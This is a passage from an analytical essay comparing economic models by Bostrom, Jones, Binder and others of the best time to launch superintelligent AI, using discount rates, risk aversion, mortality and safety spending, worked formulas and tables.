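| Good without limit | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

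Quality of life determines whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the delay, but it hardly matters if there is no discounting, because 1,400 years of life already outweigh anything that happens during the wait.

If life after launch is longer but no better, the benefit of a successful launch comes mostly in the decades and centuries after a person would otherwise have died. An impatient person gives those years little weight and cares more about not dying in a failed launch next month. If life is also better, part of the benefit starts on the day of the launch, which gives an impatient person a reason to launch sooner.

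Increasing the discount rate from zero to 3 percent raises one factor of p*, the ceiling, from 19 to 34 percent in every row of the table, but lowers the other, the now-or-never cut-off. When quality stays the same, the cut-off falls from 97 to 44 percent, which more than cancels the higher ceiling, so p* falls. When later life is ten times as good, the cut-off falls only from 99.7 to 94 percent, and p*, the risk at which to launch, rises from 19 to 32 percent.

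Bostrom says that discounting brings the launch forward when the gap in quality is "sufficiently large". Differentiating p* with respect to ρ shows how large it has to be:

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

In the standard example, a higher discount rate shortens the best delay if life after launch is more than 1.23 times as good as life now, lengthens it if the ratio is lower, and has no effect at exactly 1.23. This threshold is higher when safety progress is slower, reaching about 3.4 if the risk falls by 1 percent a year. Bostrom's tables fit this pattern. With life twice as good after launch and an 80 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 22 to 31 years. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year instead, the same change shortens the delay from 12.2 to 10.1 years.

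The ratios of two and ten are illustrations, and Bostrom doesn't estimate the true figure. Better health alone might not raise the ratio enough for discounting to shorten the delay much. Health economists usually score full health as one and death as zero. If illness lowers the current average to 0.8, curing every disease would make life 1.25 times as good, just above the break-even ratio. The best delay would then be 9.3 years without discounting and 9.2 at 3 percent. For discounting to bring the launch forward by several years, superintelligence would have to improve life in ways that go well beyond medicine.

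### Whether a planner should discount at all

Economists and philosophers have argued about discounting mainly in connection with climate change, where most of the costs of inaction fall on later generations. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the debate. The rate at issue there, the social discount rate, usually has two parts, combined in a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

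social discount rate = ρ + γ × g

Here γ is risk aversion over consumption and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The second part reflects the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to people who will be richer.

Only ρ belongs in Bostrom's formula, which counts years of life rather than dollars. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) contrast two well-known positions on the whole rate. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, used ethical principles to arrive at 1.4 percent, while William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the main climate models, based his figure of 4.5 percent on market returns. Using Nordhaus's figure as ρ would lengthen the standard delay to 12.2 years, but it would do so by wrongly making a year of life count for less because the person living it will be richer.

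Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 experts, mostly economists, about pure time preference alone. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same question to philosophers who had published on discounting, in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The philosophers' median was 0.075 percent, though only 14 of them gave a number. Both medians are well below the 1.5 percent that Bostrom labels a low rate.

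In the standard example with no gain in quality, the economists' median discount rate lengthens the optimal delay from 9.4 to 9.7 years, and the philosophers' median lengthens it by about three weeks. The choice of rate matters more when the risk falls by only 1 percent a year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is then best to launch immediately at any discount rate below about 1.35 percent, which includes both medians. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent, the optimal delay is 29 years.

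The usual argument for a rate of zero is impartiality. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues wrote that time "has no moral significance in itself", and one economist saw no reason to treat generations unequally. But in Bostrom's model the later years belong to the same people as the earlier ones, so fairness between generations doesn't determine the rate. A planner could treat every generation equally and still let individuals prefer a good year soon to a good year later. To justify a rate of zero, the planner must also hold that people are mistaken to care less about their own distant years.

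Another philosopher replied that it is acceptable to give more weight to people "nearer and dearer to us". That supports favouring the living over future generations, which a person-affecting model already does, but it doesn't support discounting a living person's later years.

An economist in the survey favoured some deference to people's own preferences. Such deference is probably the best case for a positive rate in a model of living people's interests, and it makes the effect on delay depend on how much better people expect life to become. It also raises a practical problem, because people don't discount at a constant rate. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain that hesitation. People who felt the same way about launching superintelligence might agree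 on a date, postpone the launch when the date arrived, and do the same the next time. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body free to set the date.

Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the ethical considerations they are supposed to represent. For example, another economist in the survey thought that pure time preference should reflect a catastrophic risk of about 0.2 percent a year. In the timing model, that risk has the same effect on the best date as a 0.2 percent discount rate only if it would continue after a successful launch, in which case it lengthens the standard delay slightly, to 9.5 years. If superintelligence would remove the risk, it belongs in m0 alone, and the best delay shortens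 to 8.8 years.

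## Forgone growth and how long to run a risky technology

In Bostrom's model, income matters only through the quality weight on each year of life after launch, whereas in growth models it is central. In Jones's growth model, AI raises the economic growth rate to g and carries a constant extinction hazard, δ, for as long as it runs. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it before switching it off for good.

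### The stopping rule

Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death again counting as zero. Running the AI for T years is then worth

W(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is the value of a year at the higher level of consumption. Jones assumes, for simplicity, that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Population size and the discount rate multiply the value of every option by the same amount, so neither affects the choice.

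Running the AI slightly longer adds value at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It loses value at the rate δ × u(c). The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

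If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At the start, a 1 percent chance of death is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, and a year of AI adds 10 percent, so running it is worthwhile. As people get richer, the same chance of death is as bad as losing a larger share of their consumption, and the planner stops when that share reaches 10 percent. If δ were 2 percent, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent from the start, and the planner would never run the AI.

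How soon v reaches ten depends on risk aversion over consumption, γ. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1

Today's consumption is set to 1, and the constant ū is chosen so that v starts at 6. With log utility (γ = 1), v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

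When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches ten when c is 11/7. By then, consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. The time and the risk both match Jones's table, which also gives 2.4 years and a 2 percent chance when γ is 3. When γ is 1.5, the same rule gives about eight years and an 8 percent chance.

### Why riches are a poor reason to risk death

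With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. A year at today's consumption (c = 1) is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7, so even infinite wealth justifies at most a one in seven chance of death. Running the AI for 40 years, as the log planner does, would raise the value of a year to 6.98 for survivors, but the 33 percent chance of extinction would reduce the expected value to 4.7, below today's 6.

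With log utility, a year of life after 40 years of AI growth is worth 10, or 6.7 after allowing for the chance of extinction, compared with 6 without AI. This gain is fairly small, but log utility rises with consumption without limit, so a large enough increase in consumption could justify almost any risk short of certain death.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a post that extends Jones's model, mentions Trammell's objection to a fixed ceiling on utility. A person with unlimited money today can buy medicines and electronics that nobody could buy a thousand years ago, so new products may raise the ceiling. This matters a great deal for AI, which is expected to speed up invention. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate jump to it would be 57 percent instead of 14 percent.

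The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If the hazard is 2 percent and γ is 2, the average American should refuse to run the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for more than five years. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries might therefore be more willing to take the risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

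Applying the formula to very poor people would be unwise, though, because it is set to match how Americans value their lives and is most reliable near American incomes. With γ at 2, a year of life has zero value when consumption is one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700. Below that level, the formula implies that life is worse than death, which is plainly wrong about the many people who live on less.

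### Why longer life changes the answer

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, rather than choosing when to switch it off. All the risk comes at the moment of adoption, when a catastrophe occurs with probability p. Unlike in the first model, AI can lower the death rate as well as raise growth. Even without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

If consumption starts at 1, a future with growth g is worth

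U = ū/D + 1/[(1 − γ) × (D + (γ − 1) × g)]

per person alive at the start. Here D is the death rate plus the discount rate, minus the birth rate. Adopting AI is worthwhile if p is below

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones sets the death rate at 1 percent a year and the discount rate one percentage point above the birth rate, so D is 2 percent. With γ at 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent but doesn't change the death rate, the future is worth 341.7, so the cut-off is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, D falls to 1.5 percent, the future is worth 458 and the cut-off rises to 29 percent.

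Jones's cut-offs for the other cases follow the same pattern. The last two columns assume a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| Risk aversion over consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

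When γ is 2 or 3, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth barely changes the cut-off, partly because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. When γ is 2, that growth already provides half of what infinite wealth could add, so the cut-off here is one in 14 instead of one in seven.

Halving the death rate has a far larger effect because extra consumption adds little for a person who already has plenty, while a second century of life is worth about as much per year as the first, apart from discounting. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being in the same units because people lose years of life in both cases, so a planner can trade one directly against the other. Growth contributes little to the result. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the cut-off with γ at 2 would still be about 26 percent.

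As γ rises, the growth benefits shrink towards zero and the cut-off approaches 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. This is the same formula as Bostrom's discounted now-or-never cut-off, with different numbers. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two is therefore about how far AI-driven medicine would lower the death rate. If AI cut it to Bostrom's figure of about 0.07 percent a year, Jones's cut-off with γ at 2 would be roughly 50 percent.

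Caring more about the future lowers the cut-off if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI halves mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate until D is 0.55 percent without longer life and 0.05 percent with it. For a singularity with γ at 2, the cut-off then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case and rises from 30 to 91 percent in the second. The 91 percent depends on the birth rate staying the same while fewer people die, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and lives become twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

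### From a stopping date to a starting date

Neither of Jones's models gives a starting date, because in both the danger is the same today as it would be in 20 years. Jones writes that his calculations would apply once it was no longer possible to lower the risk.

If the risk can still fall, his cut-offs are too high to serve as launch points, for the same reason that Bostrom's 97 percent is. Suppose the catastrophe probability in the second model starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, and γ is 2. If AI brings only growth, never launching is better than launching now, because 10 percent is above the cut-off of 4.9 percent. But the best plan is to launch after about 22 years, when the risk is down to 1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting about six and a half years, until the risk is about 5 percent,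 is better than either. The best wait is much longer when AI brings only growth because people get richer in the meantime anyway.

Houlden extends the first model in the same direction in three steps. The first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, and lets growth and danger build up over time instead of arriving at once. With γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it falls from 4.5 years to zero, because the growth the AI adds to the 2 percent does not justify the danger.

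In the second step, Houlden considers a six-month pause before switching on an AI that would bring 30 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent a year. Safety work during the pause cuts the hazard to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In Houlden's results, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by as much as 3.27 percent in some cases and lowered it by around 0.4 percent in others. Houlden found gains only when γ was close to 1, but this is doubtful, since solving the model as described, with γ at 2, a 2 percent discount rate and the smaller cut in the hazard, gives a gain of a little under 0.1 percent.

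In the third step, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the hazard falls by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, a planner with γ close to 1 would pause for 5 or 13 years, depending on the discount rate, and a more risk-averse planner would not pause at all. It would have been strange for the most risk-averse planners to be the least willing to wait for safer AI.

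It came from a programming error. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found a local optimum, which is better than nearby choices but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is also best at the higher levels of risk aversion. With γ at 2, a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is between 14 and 15 years. The planner then runs the AI for about six years at a hazard of roughly 0.23 percent, compared with 2.4 years at 1 percent without a pause. The total chance of extinction falls from 2.4 to 1.5 percent, even though the AI runs more than twice as long.

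The corrected result is also easier to understand. A planner with a high γ gains little from sudden riches and so loses little by postponing them, while a safer AI is worth nearly as much as before. The total gain is modest, about 1 percent of the value of the future.

### Larger populations

AI might also allow many more people to exist, or create digital minds that count morally. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) replaces Jones's birth and death rates with a single rate of population growth, which AI raises from 1 to 2 percent a year. This raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent in Jones's version to 52 percent.

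harsimony was uneasy about that answer. In this version the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify near-certain extinction, and a society that faced several such choices would eventually destroy itself. One remedy is to make extra people count for less as the population grows, much as extra consumption does in Jones's formula. Valuing the logarithm of the population brings the acceptable risk down to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved formula brings it down to 8 percent.

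The 36 percent is probably much too high. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, reasoning that shifting a utility scale changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, the same value assigned to extinction, so the formula gives no weight to people already alive and counts only population growth. With the actual population of 8.2 billion, a γ of 2 and a 3 percent discount rate, the logarithmic version gives about 10 percent, nearly all of it from higher consumption. Whether additional people should count at all is a separate moral question, but with either curved formula, counting them does little to justify a dangerous launch.

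### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion from similar assumptions. They compare a world with 1.75 percent growth and no AI takeover with one in which AI runs the economy and growth is between 5 and 40 percent. In their main case, with 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and γ of 1.5, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. It rises to 45 percent with log utility and falls to about 0.001 percent with γ of 2.

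They also consider AI that turns dangerous later. The planner in the main case would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the AI had a 0.003 percent chance of killing everyone immediately, the planner could also accept up to a 1.2 percent chance that it would kill everyone 50 years later because nobody could correct its goals. If the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would essentially never accept AI. Jones's one-off risk leaves out these later dangers, which a longer wait before launch might not reveal.

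But the figure of 0.28 percent depends mainly on the value assigned to being alive. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses a figure of six, taken from the values Americans place on their own safety. With six in place of 430 and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 to about 16 percent. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, a more believable ratio, the acceptable risk would be about 9 percent.

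Their broader point that γ matters enormously holds in a weaker form after this correction. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, raising γ lowers the acceptable risk from tens of percent to a few percent, rather than to almost nothing. Their model also leaves out any fall in mortality, which makes their planner more cautious than Jones's.

### Spending money instead of time

Investing in safety work can lower the risk with or without a pause. Houlden notes that a pause improves safety only if people invest in that work while it lasts. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer.

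The calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. They spend a share s of GDP each year for ten years, and at the end of that time a single extinction risk either happens or doesn't. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is again measured in years of consumption. Jones uses consumption of $56,000 per person here, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

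In the full model, optimal spending is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises the share to 29.5 percent.

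Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid small chances of death. It provides little evidence about how much spending on safety reduces risk, and Jones has no measurements of that effect. To allow for this, he ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the main assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

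A much smaller programme needs weaker assumptions. In his October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones describes spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $100 billion, as easy to justify. He also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety work, since AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the most a planner would pay to remove the danger entirely, which differs from the best amount to spend. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That leaves only one eighth of consumption, but an economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes eight times as large in seven years, so the sacrifice is equivalent to being seven years behind.

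Spending to reduce risk has an advantage over delay when the risk is already small. In Jones's main case, a decade of spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, a reduction of that size would justify a delay of only about seven weeks.

More time makes safety spending more effective. If the danger is 20 years away instead of five, optimal yearly safety spending in Jones's model falls from 16.9 to 10.2 percent of GDP, and the remaining risk falls from 0.78 to 0.62 percent. Nothing is lost by having the extra years in his model, because the date of the danger is fixed and nobody is postponing a cure. But if society gained those 15 years by delaying a launch that would end ageing, the risk would fall by 0.16 percentage points while nearly a third of the people now alive would die during the delay, at Bostrom's death rate.

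## Aversion to risk over length of life

Jones's answers depend heavily on risk aversion over consumption, but people can also be averse to risk over how long they live. Bostrom describes a coin flip in which heads doubles one's remaining life and tails means immediate death. The bet doesn't change the average number of years left, but he expects that people might refuse it even if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

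One explanation is that additional years are worth less to someone who already has many. Ten more years would probably matter more to a person who would otherwise live to 30 than to one who would otherwise live to 1,390. But impatience alone could lead people to refuse the bet. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a life expectancy of 80 more years is worth only 1.3 times as much as one of 40, so a coin flip between 80 years and nothing is worse than keeping the 40, even for someone with no aversion to risk.

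### Two curves for the value of extra years

Bostrom's main version uses a power function:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is the number of years a person can expect, after discounting and adjusting for quality, and γ is risk aversion over length of life. If γ is zero, twice as many years are worth twice as much. If γ is 0.26, his middle value, they are worth 2^0.74, or 1.67, times as much.

When γ is 0.26, the coin flip is acceptable only if heads multiplies the person's remaining years by at least 2^(1/0.74), or about 2.6, which is the k for which half of k^0.74 equals 1. Someone with 40 years left would need heads to give about 102 years, rather than the 80 that would be enough without risk aversion. The required multiple is 2.3 when γ is 0.15 and 2.9 when γ is 0.35.

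The now-or-never cut-off changes in the same way. 1,400 years of life is 35 times as long as 40 years but, without discounting, only 35^0.74, or 13.9, times as valuable. Launching now is therefore better than never launching if the risk is below about 93 percent (1 − 1/13.9), instead of 97 percent. Raising γ to 0.35 lowers the cut-off only to 90 percent.

As a check, Bostrom also tries an exponential function:

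u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ

He sets κ at about 0.004, which makes the two curves equally risk-averse at 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years. That is the value of life after a successful launch if it is twice as good as life now and the discount rate is 3 percent. Unlike the power function, this one has an upper limit, so no life can be worth more than 250 years at full value. People also become more cautious under this function the more they have to lose. Someone with 40 years left would take the coin flip for a 2.2-fold gain, but someone with more than about 173 years left would refuse it even if heads brought endless life.

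### Where the estimates come from

Bostrom takes his values for γ from health economics, where researchers typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85. Subtracting these from 1 gives a γ between 0.15 and 0.35.

One of the two studies he cites is *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, which appeared in its final form in 2006 as *Towards a better QALY model*. A QALY is a quality-adjusted life-year. The researchers asked 977 people in Spain how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with a given illness. They used the answers to predict how another 300 people would compare lives that combined illness with periods of full health. A power function predicted these comparisons better than a straight line or an exponential curve, and the best exponent was 0.65, which matches Bostrom's most cautious case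 rather than his middle one. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, based on an online survey of 5,367 people, also supports a power function.

The Spanish respondents, however, chose between outcomes that were certain, so their answers don't directly measure how they feel about a chance of immediate death. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the exponent may combine attitudes to risk, impatience and the falling value of extra years. Since Bostrom applies it to years he has already discounted, he may be counting impatience twice, which would make the model too cautious. But if people especially dread gambling with their lives, the model isn't cautious enough.

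Another weakness is that people's choices about the next ten years reveal little about how much they would value their ninth century of life. No one has lived that long, and it is hard to see how a survey could settle the question.

### How the best delay changes

With A, B and C defined as in the discounting model, the years a person can expect if the launch fails or succeeds are

x(fail) = A(1 − e^(−Bt))

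x(success) = x(fail) + C × e^(−Bt)

The planner then chooses t to maximise

p(t) × u(x(fail)) + (1 − p(t)) × u(x(success))

The table gives Bostrom's optimal delays in years, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent, a 3 percent discount rate, and life twice as good after launch.

| Annual fall in risk | No risk aversion | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
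| 1% | 0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a γ of 0.26 adds less than two years to the delay and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 percent. When the risk falls faster, the difference is even smaller.

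In the first row, where γ is 0.26, people wait 1.9 years while the risk falls only from 50 to 49.9 percent, which is too small a drop to explain the wait. They wait because the power function puts so much weight on the first few years of life that it is worth living a couple of them before taking the gamble. If they repeated the calculation after 1.9 years and counted only the years still ahead, they would find that they should wait almost as long again.

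This effect is small when the delay is long. For an 80 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the wait only from 122.2 to 122.6 years. By then people have already had nearly all the discounted value of an ordinary life, and they keep it whether or not the launch succeeds.

Under the assumptions in the table, a γ of 0.26 lowers the now-or-never cut-off from 72 to 61 percent. This larger change does not show in the row of Bostrom's table for no safety progress, because none of his seven starting risks falls between those two figures.

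### Averages and individual lives

Bostrom applies the curve to the average number of years in each branch, rather than to the years each person gets. When 2.5 percent of people die during a year's delay, they lose everything a successful launch would have brought them, but averaging treats this as everyone losing about 2.5 percent of that benefit. A risk-averse person would much prefer the small certain loss to the small chance of losing everything, so the model understates the harm from waiting.

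In the standard example without discounting or a gain in quality, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.7 years if the curve applies to averages, but only to 9.5 years if it applies to each person's uncertain lifespan. The second reading would also shorten the 8.4-year delay in the table above to about 7.6 years. So at the values of γ that Bostrom uses, his conclusion that risk aversion matters little is stronger than his own figures suggest.

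### When the formula breaks down

The power function, which becomes the logarithm of x when γ is exactly 1, doesn't work for any γ of 1 or more, because its value then falls without limit as x approaches zero. Dying today leaves a person with zero further years, so the formula gives it a value of minus infinity. The formula therefore rules out any act that carries a risk of immediate death, including crossing a road and an immediate launch, whether the chance of disaster is one in a billion or 99 percent.

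A short wait removes the infinity, but the resulting advice is odd. If the risk is 1 percent and will never fall, the best plan in the undiscounted model with a γ of 1 is to wait about five months, only so that people have lived a little longer before they take the same risk.

Jones can use a γ of 2 or 3 over consumption because the constant in his formula makes life at today's consumption worth more than death. Survivors' consumption only grows, so it never gets near zero, where utility drops steeply. Bostrom's formula applies γ to length of life instead, and an immediate death brings that length close to zero.

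One way to repair the formula is to count the years people have already lived, which average about 33 on Bostrom's figures. Dying now then means a life of 33 years instead of zero, so higher values of γ give usable answers. The next table applies the curve to each person's whole lifespan, again without discounting or a gain in quality, and assumes a starting risk of 50 percent.

| γ over whole lifespan | Now-or-never cut-off | Best delay, risk falls 10% a year | Best delay, risk falls 1% a year |
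|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 9.4 years | 0 |
| 1 | 79% | 9.9 years | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 11.0 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 35% | 12.2 years | 31 years |

Strong risk aversion greatly lowers the cut-off but adds less than three years to the delay when safety progress is reasonably quick. When progress is slow, it can change the optimal choice from launching immediately to waiting for decades. Nobody has shown that people's γ over a whole lifespan is as high as 2. The health studies suggest much lower values, but they concern much shorter periods.

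### Why risk aversion matters more in growth models

The size of γ explains part of the contrast with Jones. In Jones's model, with a γ of 2 over consumption, infinite wealth makes a year of life only one sixth more valuable than it is today. A γ of 0.26 over length of life also reduces the gain in Bostrom's model, but living 35 times as long is still worth 14 times as much.

But the table shows that the delay barely changes even when γ is as high as Jones's, provided safety work is making good progress. In a growth model, by contrast, people stand to gain consumption and lose their lives. Raising γ over consumption shrinks the gain but not the loss, so the gamble looks worse.

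In a lifespan model, risk aversion over length of life similarly reduces the loss from dying before launch and the loss from a failed launch, so it has little effect on the balance between them. It favours waiting mainly because waiting gives people some ordinary years before a launch that might kill them. Those years count for more when risk aversion is stronger, and they can determine whether waiting is better when safety work is removing little risk.

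Jones's finding that longer lives justify much larger risks than higher consumption does also depends on the assumption that people are not averse to risk over length of life. If people valued extra years less as their lives grew longer, the highest risk worth accepting in his model for AI that lowers the death rate would fall too.

### If the value of a long life had a limit

With a γ below 1, the power function has no upper limit, so a long enough life can justify almost any risk in a choice between now and never. For a life of a billion years, the cut-off at a γ of 0.26 is above 99.999 percent. Bostrom told the commenter who had proposed such long lifespans that they need not favour an immediate launch once the model includes discounting and diminishing value. At his values of γ, most of this effect comes from discounting.

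If the value of a life has an upper limit, extending it soon adds little to the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 applied to the whole lifespan, replacing a 1,400-year life with an endless one raises the highest acceptable risk only from 52 to 56 percent. In general, if an ordinary life already has 80 percent of the maximum value, launching now can be better than never launching only when the risk is below 20 percent.

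A limit has less effect on the delay unless it is tight. Bostrom's exponential curve, applied to each person's undiscounted lifespan, is mathematically the same as a discount rate of 0.4 percent a year. It lowers the now-or-never cut-off from 97 to 84 percent, but lengthens the delay in the standard example only from 9.4 to 9.7 years. A much tighter limit, such as one based on the view that a full life ends at about seventy, would lengthen the delay considerably more.

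## Other catastrophes, future generations and differences between people

In the lifespan models, the reason to hurry is that people now alive are dying. On an impersonal view this reason almost disappears, because humanity is far less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, each able to support 10 billion people. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Taken alone, this seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

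Bostrom concluded instead that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. If humanity's future would last a billion years, 10 million years is 1 percent of it.

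That figure counts only the time lost, not the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes alone is below one in 870,000. At exactly that rate, humanity would have about a one in 100,000 chance of lasting 10 million years. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, cutting a launch risk from 10 to 9 percent justifies waiting only about 11 years.

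### The best launch date for humanity

Binder's 2021 model turns this comparison into a launch date. Humanity faces a constant background extinction hazard, b, until launch, and a successful launch ends it. The chance of lasting t years is e^(−bt), and the launch then goes well with probability 1 − p(t). The chance of reaching a safe future is therefore

S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))

Binder ignores everything that happens before launch, treats all good futures as equally good, and leaves out futures worse than extinction.

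Differentiating S(t), setting the result to zero and dividing by e^(−bt) gives

r × p(t) − b × (1 − p(t)) = 0

The first term is the yearly gain from a safer launch. The second is the chance of dying out during the year and so missing a launch that would have gone well. Solving for p(t) gives the risk at which to launch, and from that the delay:

p* = b/(b + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (b + r)/b]

The lifespan formula was p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If nobody died after a successful launch, m1 would be zero and the two formulas would differ only in the hazard. The table compares them for a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

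| | Best for existing people's life expectancy | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard before launch | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Risk at which to launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Best delay | 8 months | 29 years |
| Average further life of people now alive | 1,120 years | 690 years |
| Chance that humanity survives | 81% | 96% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the hazard. If the hazard is 2.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, Binder's formula gives a delay of about five months. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer can therefore still disagree by decades about when to launch it.

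Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent exaggerates the gap. If the death rate among people now alive instead starts at the actual 0.8 percent and rises as they age, their best delay is nearly seven years rather than eight months. That is still 22 years shorter than the best delay for humanity.

The best delay also differs between the two models when safety progress is slow. If a 20 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best in the lifespan model, while the best delay in the model for humanity is 79 years.

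### How large the other dangers are

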